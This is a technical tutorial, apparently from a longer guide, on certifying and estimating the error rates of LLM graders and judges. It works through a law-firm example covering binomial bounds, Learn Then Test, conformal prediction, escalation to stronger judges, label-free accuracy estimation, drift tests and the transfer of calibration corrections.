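So the firm can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate among accepted grades is below 5 percent. With 58 memos the probability would be 0.051, just above the 0.05 limit. The confidence describes the procedure. If many firms used it, at most 5 percent of those with a bad threshold would approve that threshold.

For a maximum error rate $\alpha$ and a permitted chance $\delta$ of wrongly approving a threshold, the number of error-free documents is

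$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\delta$ at 5 percent, a 10 percent limit requires 29 documents and a 1 percent limit requires 299. Only accepted documents count toward the required number, so if the threshold accepts 40 percent of memos, the lawyers have to grade about 148 memos to get 59 accepted ones.

The calculation assumes that the calibration memos are independent draws from the same source as the memos the firm will grade later. Fifty-nine perfect grades on school essays would not show how accurate the grader is on memos. The firm has to repeat the test if it changes the grader, the prompt or the rubric, and the guarantee no longer holds if the memos change. Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies to the average across accepted memos, so the error rate on tax memos alone could be much higher.

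### Allowing some errors and trying several thresholds

Requiring a perfect record is wasteful. If the true error rate is 2 percent, well within the limit, the grader still has only a 30 percent chance of getting 59 memos right in a row. Selective risk control allows some errors in exchange for more documents. With $K$ errors among $n$ accepted documents, the threshold passes if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \binom{n}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{n-k} \le \delta.$$

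The left side is the chance of seeing $K$ errors or fewer if the true error rate were exactly $\alpha$. With $K=0$ it reduces to the earlier calculation. For a 5 percent limit and 95 percent confidence:

| Errors found | Accepted documents needed | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% |
| 1 | 93 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 181 | 2.2% |
| 9 | 311 | 2.9% |

With 311 documents, a grader whose true error rate is 2 percent passes about 90 percent of the time.

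The firm will probably want to try several thresholds, and each one adds another chance that a bad threshold passes by luck. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds corrects for this. With 20 thresholds, each has to pass at $\delta = 0.0025$ instead of 0.05, which requires 117 error-free documents instead of 59.

A method called Learn Then Test can avoid that penalty. The firm fixes an order in advance, say 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, tests each threshold at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. The firm can approve a bad threshold only if it wrongly passes the first bad one in the order, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$. But the strictest threshold may accept too few documents to pass the test, and then the procedure stops immediately, so it is better to start from a threshold that accepts a reasonable number.

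Messoudi and Mansar compared Learn Then Test with two simpler methods. They used nine scoring systems, including models with 0.6 and 0.8 billion parameters, on six datasets for moderation, safety and document filtering, with error limits from 5 to 50 percent. The "face value" rule takes the system's probabilities as accurate, so with a 5 percent limit it allows any item with a stated risk below 5 percent. The "best on calibration data" rule picks the most permissive threshold whose error on the calibration data was within the limit. For Learn Then Test, they set $\delta$ to 10 percent.

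| Rule | Settings with a measurable result, of 282 | Over the limit on test data | Average excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 250 | 42.0% | 7.09 |
| Best on calibration data | 209 | 51.7% | 1.17 |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.10 |

A threshold chosen to just meet the limit on one sample should miss it on another about half the time, so the 51.7 percent is unsurprising, and the misses were usually small. Trusting the probabilities led to much worse failures. Learn Then Test was the safest method, but it often found no usable threshold. At a 5 percent limit, it found one in only 10 of 47 cases.

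Calibration documents can compensate for a model's inaccurate probabilities, as they did for the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters. On a set of prompt injections (texts that try to make a chatbot follow an attacker's instructions), the model ranked texts very well (AUROC 0.968), but its probabilities were badly calibrated (ECE 0.474). When the probabilities were taken at face value with a 15 percent limit, attacks made up 47.8 percent of the allowed texts. The threshold from Learn Then Test cut this share to 13.5 percent and still allowed 93.1 percent of the harmless texts.

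Picking the largest threshold that looks safe can fail even when the method includes a small safety margin. As the threshold loosens, the observed error rate rises with each wrong score and falls with each right one, so the search may stop where the rate is low by chance. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed an exact example in which a published method of this kind exceeds its error limit. They propose starting from a stricter threshold already known to be safe and loosening it only slightly. Suppose that threshold accepts 40 percent of documents with 2 percent errors, and the limit is 10 percent. With 1,000 calibration documents, their formula lets the loosened threshold accept at most 35 more of them. This guarantee is weaker than the one above because it limits the error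 rate averaged over possible calibration sets.

### Intervals for numerical scores

The methods so far need a tolerance that divides scores into right and wrong. Conformal prediction instead gives each grade an interval, and it needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed. The firm takes the absolute errors on $n$ calibration memos, sorts them, and finds the one at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

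where $\lceil\;\rceil$ means rounding up. If this error is $\hat q$, every new grade $\hat y$ gets the interval $\hat y \pm \hat q$.

The ten memos had errors of 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12, 16 and 25 points. For an 80 percent interval, $k$ is 8.8 rounded up to 9, so $\hat q$ is 16. When ranked with these ten, the error on a new memo from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 11 places. Nine of those places are within 16 points, so the new error has at least a 9/11 chance, or about 82 percent, of being within 16 points. For a 95 percent interval, $k$ would be 11, but there are only ten errors. The method needs at least 19 memos to give a finite 95 percent interval.

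The firm can make the intervals vary in width by dividing each error by a trust signal, such as the spread of an ensemble, before sorting the errors. It then multiplies the resulting $\hat q$ by a new memo's spread, which gives wider intervals where the models disagree.

When there are only a few possible grades, the method returns a set of grades instead of an interval. Karim, Wang and Yuan (2025) applied it in *Beyond the Score* to essay-grading models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using a target of 90 percent. A set with one grade means the model is confident, and an essay with a larger set goes to a person.

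| Essays | Possible grades | Accuracy of Llama 3 8B | Sets containing the true grade | Average size of set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American school essays (ASAP) | 11 | 54% | 91% | 2.81 |
| TOEFL English test | 3 | 77% | 89% | 1.29 |
| Cambridge English exam | 3 | 66% | 88% | 1.74 |

The 90 percent is an average over all essays, so it may not hold for those that get a single grade, which are the ones a school would accept. Suppose 71 percent of the TOEFL sets held one grade and the other 29 percent held two grades, one of which was always correct. This would fit the averages in the table, but about 15 percent of the single grades would be wrong. A school that accepts single grades should therefore test their error rate separately, with the binomial method above.

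Valid intervals can also be too wide to help. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine conformal methods on larger judges that rated texts from 1 to 5. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the method they considered best balanced produced 90 percent intervals for news summary coherence that averaged 2.62 points wide, on a scale that spans only four. On reasoning tasks with about 200 examples each, its intervals contained the human rating only 84 to 86 percent of the time. They attribute this to the small calibration sets. But the basic conformal method reaches its target on average at any sample size, so part of the shortfall probably comes from how the more elaborate methods fit their intervals.

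### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A stronger model can do some of the reviewing more cheaply than a person. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* tested this with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and a much smaller reward model, with 8 billion parameters, that compares two answers. The table gives results on RewardBench when the system sent the most uncertain pairs of answers to DeepSeek-R1, and when it sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

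| Share of pairs sent | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Time | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 107 s | 87.3% | 107 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 245 s | 87.5% | 208 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 540 s | 88.2% | 361 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 609 s | 89.1% | 541 s |
| 100% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 92.3% | 1,113 s |

Sending the most uncertain 42.5 percent of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved most of the accuracy gain from sending every pair, in a little over half the time. DeepSeek-R1 took longer on uncertain pairs, so comparing equal numbers of pairs somewhat overstates the benefit of selecting by uncertainty. For about 540 seconds of computing, accuracy is 90.6 percent with uncertain pairs and 89.1 percent with random ones, still a clear advantage. On the harder RM-Bench, sending the most uncertain 44.1 percent of pairs raised accuracy from 68.0 to 81.9 percent, compared with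 77.1 percent for random pairs and 88.1 percent for sending every pair.

A stronger judge can still make mistakes when it reviews scores. On RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, DeepSeek-R1 alone was right 95.5 percent of the time and the reward model 95.8 percent, so replacing the reward model with DeepSeek-R1 would not have improved accuracy. The researchers tried a list of thresholds without setting an error limit, so the system does not guarantee the accuracy of the verdicts it accepts.

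Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, published in August, do set a limit. Their judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, decide whether another model's answer to a factual question is true. If the entropy of the verdict is low enough, the system accepts it. Otherwise it searches the web, shows the judge the top three results and asks again. If the new verdict is still too uncertain, the system abstains and leaves the case for a person. Both thresholds come from calibration questions and a binomial bound. These are the results for Qwen3-8B judging answers from the same model, with an error limit of 20 percent:

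| Questions | Judge's accuracy, without and with search | Accepted without search | Accepted with both steps | Error among accepted | Accepted with both steps, corrected for trying many thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71%, 84% | 59% | 100% | 16% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 54%, 79% | 7% | 82% | 18% | 5% |
| PopQA | 44%, 88% | 3% | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 58%, 76% | 5% | 74% | 18% | 30% |

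The error stayed within the limit on every dataset. On TriviaQA and PopQA, the judge with search was accurate enough to meet the limit across all questions, so the thresholds only reduced the number of searches. At a stricter limit of 5 percent, the system accepted only 12 percent of the TriviaQA verdicts and almost none from the other datasets.

The main results also lack a full guarantee, because the system tried every pair of thresholds in the calibration data and kept the pair that accepted the most verdicts. The last column shows the results after correcting for this. The correction removes almost all the coverage on Natural Questions, though it is stricter than necessary because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same verdicts.

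The second step helped even without web evidence. In a control that gave the judge the second prompt with no search results, the share of accepted verdicts on HotpotQA rose from 5 to 57 percent. With real evidence, it reached 74 percent. It makes sense to try a second prompt before paying for searches.

The number of searches depends on the judge. On TriviaQA, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 settled about 45 percent of the cases without searching, and the 4-billion-parameter version only 9 percent. Because search results change over time, Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches for two of the datasets three months later. Fewer than half of the pages were the same, but the old thresholds still kept the error below the limit.

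### Combining several signals

A threshold needs one number, so a developer with several signals has to combine them. A system published in May 2026 does this by plain averaging. Yu, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs*, trained a model with one billion parameters to copy 52 values, such as heart volumes, from the written reports of heart scans. It learned from the output of a 20-billion-parameter model. The system gives every value three scores between 0 and 1:

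- Plausibility compares the value $v$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in published reference data, using $\exp\big(-\tfrac12\big(\tfrac{v-\mu}{6\sigma}\big)^2\big)$.
- Stability compares three runs at a temperature of 0.3. Two runs that return $a$ and $b$ score $\exp\big(-2\,\tfrac{|a-b|}{a+b}\big)$, and the system averages the three pairs.
- Consistency uses the same formula to compare the value with one calculated from other values in the report. For example, the ejection fraction is the volume pumped per beat as a percentage of the full volume.

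If there is no reference range or no suitable equation, the corresponding score defaults to 0.7. A person reviews any value whose average score falls below 0.7.

In a sample of 100 values below 0.7, 42 were wrong, compared with one in a sample of 100 above 0.7. By the binomial calculation, one error in 100 is just enough to show that the error rate above 0.7 is under 5 percent. This result may not apply to the small model, which made only 40 errors in all 220 test reports. The sample with 42 errors presumably came from somewhere else, perhaps the larger model's output.

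Averaging can hide a serious warning. Suppose healthy ejection fractions average 60 percent with a standard deviation of 5 (invented figures), and compare two reports:

| Case | Plausibility | Stability | Consistency | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report gives 60, but the model extracts 30 every time | 0.61 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| The patient is ill, and 30 is correct | 0.61 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.61 |

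One of the two values is wrong. With a threshold of 0.7, a developer who uses the average score would accept both, and one who uses the lowest score would flag both. Either rule would separate the right value from the wrong one with a different threshold, which the developer would have to choose using values already known to be right or wrong.

Taking the lowest score makes sense when each signal detects a different kind of failure and rarely gives a false alarm. A value that contradicts the rest of the report needs checking however stable it is. But false alarms add up, so three independent signals that each flag 5 percent of good values will together flag about 14 percent. Missing signals should be left out, because a default of 0.7 would cap the lowest score at 0.7 without any evidence of a problem.

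Averaging is better when the signals are noisy measurements of the same thing and about equally good. Suppose two signals are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, and right and wrong scores differ by $d_1$ standard deviations on one and $d_2$ on the other. On their average, the difference is

$$d = \frac{d_1+d_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad \text{with} \quad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

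Averaging two uncorrelated signals that each have an AUROC of 0.76 gives 0.84. Averaging one such signal with pure noise gives only 0.69, which is worse than using the signal alone. Adding a weaker signal helps only if its own AUROC is above about 0.62, which fits Nguyen's finding that plain averaging made results worse. The benefit also shrinks if the signals are correlated, as two measures of the same model's confidence probably would be.

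Learned weights can handle unequal and correlated signals, but learning them requires checked scores from the kind of document the firm will grade. With only a few dozen checked scores, the weights may fit chance patterns in the sample, so an average of the two or three best signals is probably safer. The firm also needs to learn the weights and test the threshold on separate documents, or the calibration errors will look too low.

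If the weights are fixed before calibration, a bad combination reduces the number of scores the firm can accept but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. Badshah and colleagues saw this when they replaced entropy with a signal trained to predict the judge's errors. At a 10 percent error limit on HotpotQA, the share of accepted verdicts rose from 4 to 44 percent. At a 5 percent limit on TriviaQA, it fell from 12 percent to zero. The error stayed within the limit both times.

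## Judging a whole new collection with few or no labels

Suppose the law firm has 5,000 new memos and wants to know what share of them the grader would grade correctly before deciding whether to use it. Lawyers could estimate this by grading a random sample themselves. If the true accuracy is 70 percent, a sample of 50 memos will give an estimate within about 13 points of it 95 percent of the time. Several methods try to avoid even that work by estimating accuracy from the scoring models' outputs. In one respect this is easier than finding individual wrong grades, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out over a large collection.

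### Estimating accuracy from confidence

One estimate of accuracy is the average confidence. For the ten memos in the earlier table, it is 79 percent, nine points above the true accuracy. The estimate is correct only if the confidence values are calibrated on average for the new documents, and those of a grader trained on essays may not be calibrated for memos.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed counting the documents whose confidence is above a threshold instead. The developer uses labelled documents of the old kind to find a threshold $t$ such that the share of documents above it equals the accuracy. The estimated accuracy on a new collection is the share of its documents above the same $t$. Suppose the grader is right on 80 percent of held-out essays, and 80 percent of them have a confidence of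 at least 0.80, so $t$ is 0.80. Six of the ten memos reach 0.80, so the estimate is 60 percent, while the true accuracy is 70 percent.

This method doesn't need calibrated confidence. The share above the threshold equals the accuracy whenever there are as many wrong scores above it as right scores below it. Among the ten memos, one wrong score is above 0.80 and two right scores are below it, which explains the ten-point error. The method therefore assumes that the balance found on essays will also hold on memos. A batch of polished memos that rely on overruled cases would break this balance, because the grader would score all of them wrongly with high confidence. On image and text benchmarks, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

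*Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) is the best recent test on text. Nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters answered questions from ten mathematics and science benchmarks. The researchers set thresholds using labelled answers from one to four of these benchmarks, then estimated accuracy on the rest. The median error was between 8 and 20 percentage points, depending on the signal. The best signal was the highest entropy at any token of the answer.

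If accuracy is 70 percent, estimating it by grading about 20 randomly chosen answers would also give a typical error of 8 points. Grading three would give a typical error of about 20 points. A firm that can get two dozen memos graded may get an estimate as accurate as the best of these.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also trained a small classifier to predict from an answer's entropy values whether it was right, and averaged the predictions to estimate overall accuracy. The median error was 20 to 27 points, depending on the model, when they trained on one benchmark, and 6 to 16 points when they trained on four. The choice of benchmarks mattered more than the type of classifier, and training sets that were all easy or all hard gave the worst estimates. This makes sense, since a training set of only easy questions contains few wrong answers.

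How well the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones barely predicted how accurate its estimate for a benchmark was. Some estimates were good even when the classifier was close to guessing on single answers, because the noise averaged out. So a signal that is useless for choosing which memos to review could still help judge the whole collection.

The method was less reliable on chat replies. GPT-5.4 Mini scored replies in 11 categories, and a predictor trained on ten of them estimated the average score for the eleventh. For four of the nine models, the predictions correlated well with the actual scores (0.79 to 0.91). For the other five, the correlation was between −0.22 and 0.54 and could not be distinguished from zero. Good results on mathematics and science didn't guarantee good results on chat, so a firm would need some scored replies to check whether the method works for its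 own model. A grader that outputs a single token would provide much less entropy data than these long answers did.

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of estimate into a statistical test. A logistic regression uses 12 confidence signals to estimate the probability that each of the classifier's labels is right. The filter then compares the average probability for the new collection with the average for labelled test data. It returns "suitable" if the test shows that accuracy has not dropped by more than a chosen margin, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For a classifier of toxic comments, 93.3 percent of the filter's decisions were correct, but the new comments came from the same source as the training comments, so this result doesn't show how well the filter works on unfamiliar text. On satellite images from a different distribution, 91.9 percent of its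 decisions were correct.

The filter's guarantee requires the predictions to be about right on average for the new documents. Pouget and colleagues recommend checking this with a small labelled sample. Suppose the filter estimates 85 percent accuracy on essays, where the true figure is 84, and 82 percent on a sample of graded memos, where the true figure is 75. It overestimates accuracy by 1 point on the essays and 7 points on the memos, so a permitted drop of 5 points becomes 5 + 1 − 7 = −1. The firm should then approve the memos only if their estimated accuracy is at least 1 point higher than the essays'.

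### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Agreement between two graders can also indicate how accurate they are. If two pass-or-fail graders each have accuracy $a$ and make independent errors, they agree on a share $a^2 + (1-a)^2$ of the documents. Agreement of 82 percent then means that each is right 90 percent of the time. (It is also what two graders that were right 10 percent of the time would produce, so one has to assume that they are better than chance.)

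The weak point is the assumption that the graders make independent errors. If both graders misjudge the same 10 percent of the memos and make independent errors on the rest, 82 percent agreement means an accuracy of only about 80 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that language models share many of their mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine judges was worth about two independent ones. Some overlap is natural because certain items are hard for everyone, so the paper simulates how accurate the majority would be if the judges voted independently given each item's correct label and difficulty.

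*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to use agreement without assuming independence. When researchers plot many neural networks' accuracy on old data against their accuracy on new data, the points often lie close to a straight line. The paper found that agreement between pairs of networks often follows nearly the same line, and agreement requires no labels. Suppose one pair of graders agrees on 90 percent of essays and 80 percent of memos, and another pair agrees on 80 and 65 percent. The line through these points is

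$$\text{new} = 1.5 \times \text{old} - 0.55,$$

so a grader with 85 percent accuracy on essays should have about 72.5 percent on memos. In practice one would use many more pairs. If their agreement rates don't lie near a line, the method shouldn't be used. If they do, the user still has to assume that accuracy follows the same line, which the paper does not claim is universal.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found matching lines for language models fine-tuned to answer questions. In its comparison on four image collections, treating agreement itself as the accuracy gave average errors of 17 to 32 percent, while using the line reduced them to between 2 and 15 percent. For a law firm, the main obstacle is that the method needs several graders trained for the same task.

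### Testing for drift

Drift tests instead check whether the new documents could have come from the same source as the old ones. *ASK-NN* (2026) uses nearest neighbours to compare the embeddings of two samples of text. With enough texts, it could distinguish human writing from machine writing. But on real text, its standard formula could produce false alarms more or less often than intended.

Shuffling the labels fixed this. The tester mixes the two samples, randomly relabels the texts as "old" or "new" many times, and counts how often the shuffled samples differ at least as much as the real ones. If they do so less than 5 percent of the time, the tester reports drift.

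*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that tests for drift in the inputs are independent of the model's performance and can raise an alarm when accuracy has not fallen. In a large collection, even a new page header could trigger an alarm. Using drift as a warning about accuracy requires assuming that more drift means more errors.

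Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested that assumption on models that write answers. They trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on requests that real users had sent to chatbots. They then compared each model with a matched model trained on requests like the new ones, using GPT-4o to choose the better answer. The similarity scores in the table are MAUVE scores, which averaged 0.96 for random samples of the same requests.

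| Source of the new requests | Similarity to training requests | Lost to the matched model | Beat the matched model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| A different group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| A different place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The requests from different users had drifted least, yet models did about as badly on them as on requests from different places, which had drifted most. Losses over time were much lower, partly because the matched model's training data for later periods also covered the earlier months, so the two models had more in common. Still, drift and losses rose together as more months passed. A firm could perhaps use a drift score to compare this year's memos with last year's, but not to compare a change of year with a change of client.

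*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor that uses disagreement between models and is meant to ignore harmless drift. The monitor has guarantees under certain assumptions, but its real-world tests used images and healthcare data.

### Why some assumption is always necessary

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab prove briefly that no method can guarantee calibrated confidence on new documents from unlabelled data alone. Suppose every document in a new collection looks the same to the grader and gets the same score. Depending on the standards the lawyers apply, either 75 percent or 25 percent of these scores are right. The documents and scores are identical in both cases, so any method must give the same probability $q$ that a score is right. Its errors in the two cases are $|q-0.75|$ and $|q-0.25|$, and at least one of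 them is 0.25 or more. Even the safest answer, 0.5, is off by 0.25 in both.

Garg and colleagues prove that no one can determine a classifier's accuracy on new documents without assumptions that fix how the correct labels depend on the new text. This holds even for someone who knows the exact distribution of the old documents and their labels, and the exact distribution of the new documents, so collecting more of either kind of data would not remove the need for assumptions.

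Two reasonable assumptions can give quite different answers. Suppose a crude grader passes every formal text and fails every informal one. In a set of 200 labelled essays, 90 of the 100 that deserve to pass are formal, and so are 40 of the 100 that deserve to fail. The grader is right on 150 essays, or 75 percent. In the new collection, 45 percent of the texts are formal.

| Assumption | What stays the same | Accuracy on the new collection |
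|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 69% of formal texts deserve to pass, and 86% of informal ones deserve to fail | 78% |
| Label shift | 90% of good texts are formal, and 40% of poor ones are | 63% |

Under label shift, only 10 percent of the new texts should pass, and the grader is worse at recognising poor texts. The unlabelled texts fit both assumptions equally well, so to tell which one holds, the firm would have to know something about where the texts came from or grade some of them.

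### Carrying a confidence correction to new documents

A firm that wants trustworthy confidence values could correct them on essays and hope that the correction also works on memos. Temperature scaling, described earlier, divides the log-odds of the confidence by a constant $T$. Platt scaling also shifts them by a constant $b$:

$$g(c) = \sigma\!\left(a\ln\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right).$$

Temperature scaling is the special case with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. In both methods, the developer chooses the constants that give the labelled outcomes the highest probability.

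The extra constant makes Platt scaling more flexible, but it also reflects how often scores were right in the old collection. If the old documents were hard and most scores were wrong, the fit might give $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1$, which lowers a confidence of 0.9 to 0.52. On easier documents that would be far too low. Temperature scaling never moves a value from one side of 0.5 to the other, and with $T = 2$ it lowers the same 0.9 to 0.75.

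Importance weighting tries to adapt the correction by giving more weight to old documents that resemble the new ones. The weight of a document $x$ is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

Suppose short texts make up 10 percent of the essays and 40 percent of the memos. Each short essay gets a weight of 4, and each longer one gets 2/3. If the grader is right on 60 percent of short essays and 90 percent of longer ones, its accuracy is 87 percent without weights and 78 percent with them. The 78 percent figure is correct for the memos if length is the only relevant difference between them and the essays.

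The same weighting works for any loss, including the one used to fit Platt scaling. It assumes that the scoring rule hasn't changed and that the old collection contains some documents of every new kind. The developer also has to estimate the weights, usually from a classifier trained to distinguish old texts from new ones.

The first assumption can fail if something relevant is missing from the text. For example, the correct grade for a memo may depend on the client's original question. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that standard adjustments address only the observable part of a shift. They calculate how bad performance could be for a given strength of the unobserved part, but a user without new labels has to assume that strength.

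### An audit of 1,176 transfers

Afrin and Shihab tested whether such corrections still work when the task changes. Their 13 judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12 open models with 1.1 to 9.2 billion parameters. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a small model's answer, and stated the probability that the small model's answer was correct. The test covered eight domains, including mathematics, summaries, computer code and several kinds of factual question.

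A transfer means fitting a correction for one judge on one domain and applying it to another domain. Eight judges and 56 ordered pairs of domains gave 448 main transfers. Five more judges and a second set of answers brought the total to 1,176.

A transfer counted as harmful if the corrected probabilities had a worse Brier score on the new domain than the original ones, however small the difference. These are the results for the 448 main transfers:

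| Correction | Labels used to fit it | Average change in Brier score | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 from the old domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | 24 from the old domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from the old domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

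Platt scaling worked clearly better with 16 labels from the new domain than with 24 from the old one. For temperature scaling the benefit was small, and the uncertainty ranges for the two harm rates (2 to 26 percent and 0 to 24 percent) overlap almost completely. Much of the gap between 34 and 9 percent therefore comes from the choice of method. In a fifth of the old-domain Platt fits, $a$ was almost zero, so the correction gave nearly every answer the same confidence.

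The best method in the table lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 for the original probabilities to 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 from stating 0.5 for every answer. Temperature scaling helped mainly by pulling very overconfident values towards 0.5.

Stronger judges had less room to improve. For the four additional judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the original Brier score was 0.299, and Platt scaling fitted on the old domain did harm in 55 percent of transfers. Fitting it on 16 labels from the new domain still improved the score by 0.118 on average.

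The difference in a judge's accuracy between the two domains was a weak predictor of whether corrections would fail. Its correlation with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and only 0.09 on the second set of answers. The original probabilities' Brier score on the 16 new labels was a better predictor on both sets of answers.

The gap can be misleading. Suppose half of a judge's answers get a probability of 0.25 and half get 0.75, and these values are perfectly calibrated on the old domain, so accuracy there is 50 percent. Now suppose that on the new domain the 0.25 answers are right 75 percent of the time and the 0.75 answers are right 25 percent of the time. Accuracy is still 50 percent and the gap is zero, but every probability is off by 0.5.

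Importance weighting changed nothing because the domains had too little in common. A classifier could tell old questions from new ones almost perfectly, and the final weights were nearly all equal. In a simulated shift with enough overlap, the same code lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, close to the result with the true weights. The firm should expect similar trouble with importance weighting if almost no school essays resemble legal memos. A correction that assumed label shift was the only method that made the main results worse on average, and it made them worse in 49 percent of transfers.

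Each domain had only 40 answers, and each test used 24 of them. A few unusual answers could therefore decide whether a single transfer counted as harmful, so only the averages mean much. The reference labels came from automatic rules, and those for summaries were particularly doubtful.

### Correcting a pass rate with labelled documents

Often the firm needs only one figure for the whole collection, such as the share of memos that deserve to pass. The share that the grader passes is usually biased, but a labelled sample can correct it. The sample provides the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of good documents that it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of poor documents that it fails. If $\theta$ is the true share of good documents, the grader passes a share

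$$p = \text{sensitivity}\times\theta + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 70 percent of the memos, the corrected rate is 0.5/0.7, or 71 percent. The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the grader passed only 30 percent, the corrected rate would be 0.1/0.7, or 14 percent, because most of the passes would be mistakes.

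*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explains when a user can reuse these error rates on new documents. The judge and prompt must be the same, and the judge must be as likely as before to pass a good document and to pass a poor one. The proportion of good documents can change. This is the label-shift assumption again, and the audit suggests that it often fails between very different tasks. If the poor memos are more polished than the poor essays were, specificity might fall from 0.8 to 0.6. A pass rate of 70 percent would then mean that 60 percent of the memos are good, rather than 71 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long documents, which would help if differences in length caused the error rates to change.

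A common alternative adds the average difference between human and machine labels in the sample (human minus machine) to the raw rate. This works if the sample comes from the new collection, but not if the sample has a different share of good documents. In a sample that is half good and half poor, the grader above would pass 55 percent, so the difference is −5 points. Adding that to the memos' raw rate gives 65 percent instead of 71. Lee and colleagues confirmed this kind of bias in simulations.

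The corrected rate also has sampling error. With 1,000 ungraded memos and 200 labelled documents, half good and half poor, the 95 percent interval around 71 percent is roughly ±8 points. If lawyers instead graded a random 200 of the new memos and the firm ignored the grader, the interval would be about ±6 points, and the firm wouldn't have to assume anything about error rates. Lee and colleagues show that the correction can be more precise than human grading alone for the same number of labels, if the ungraded collection is very large and the grader is accurate enough. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be at least about 85 percent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough. The correction is therefore most useful when the firm already has suitable labelled documents, or when its grader is very accurate.
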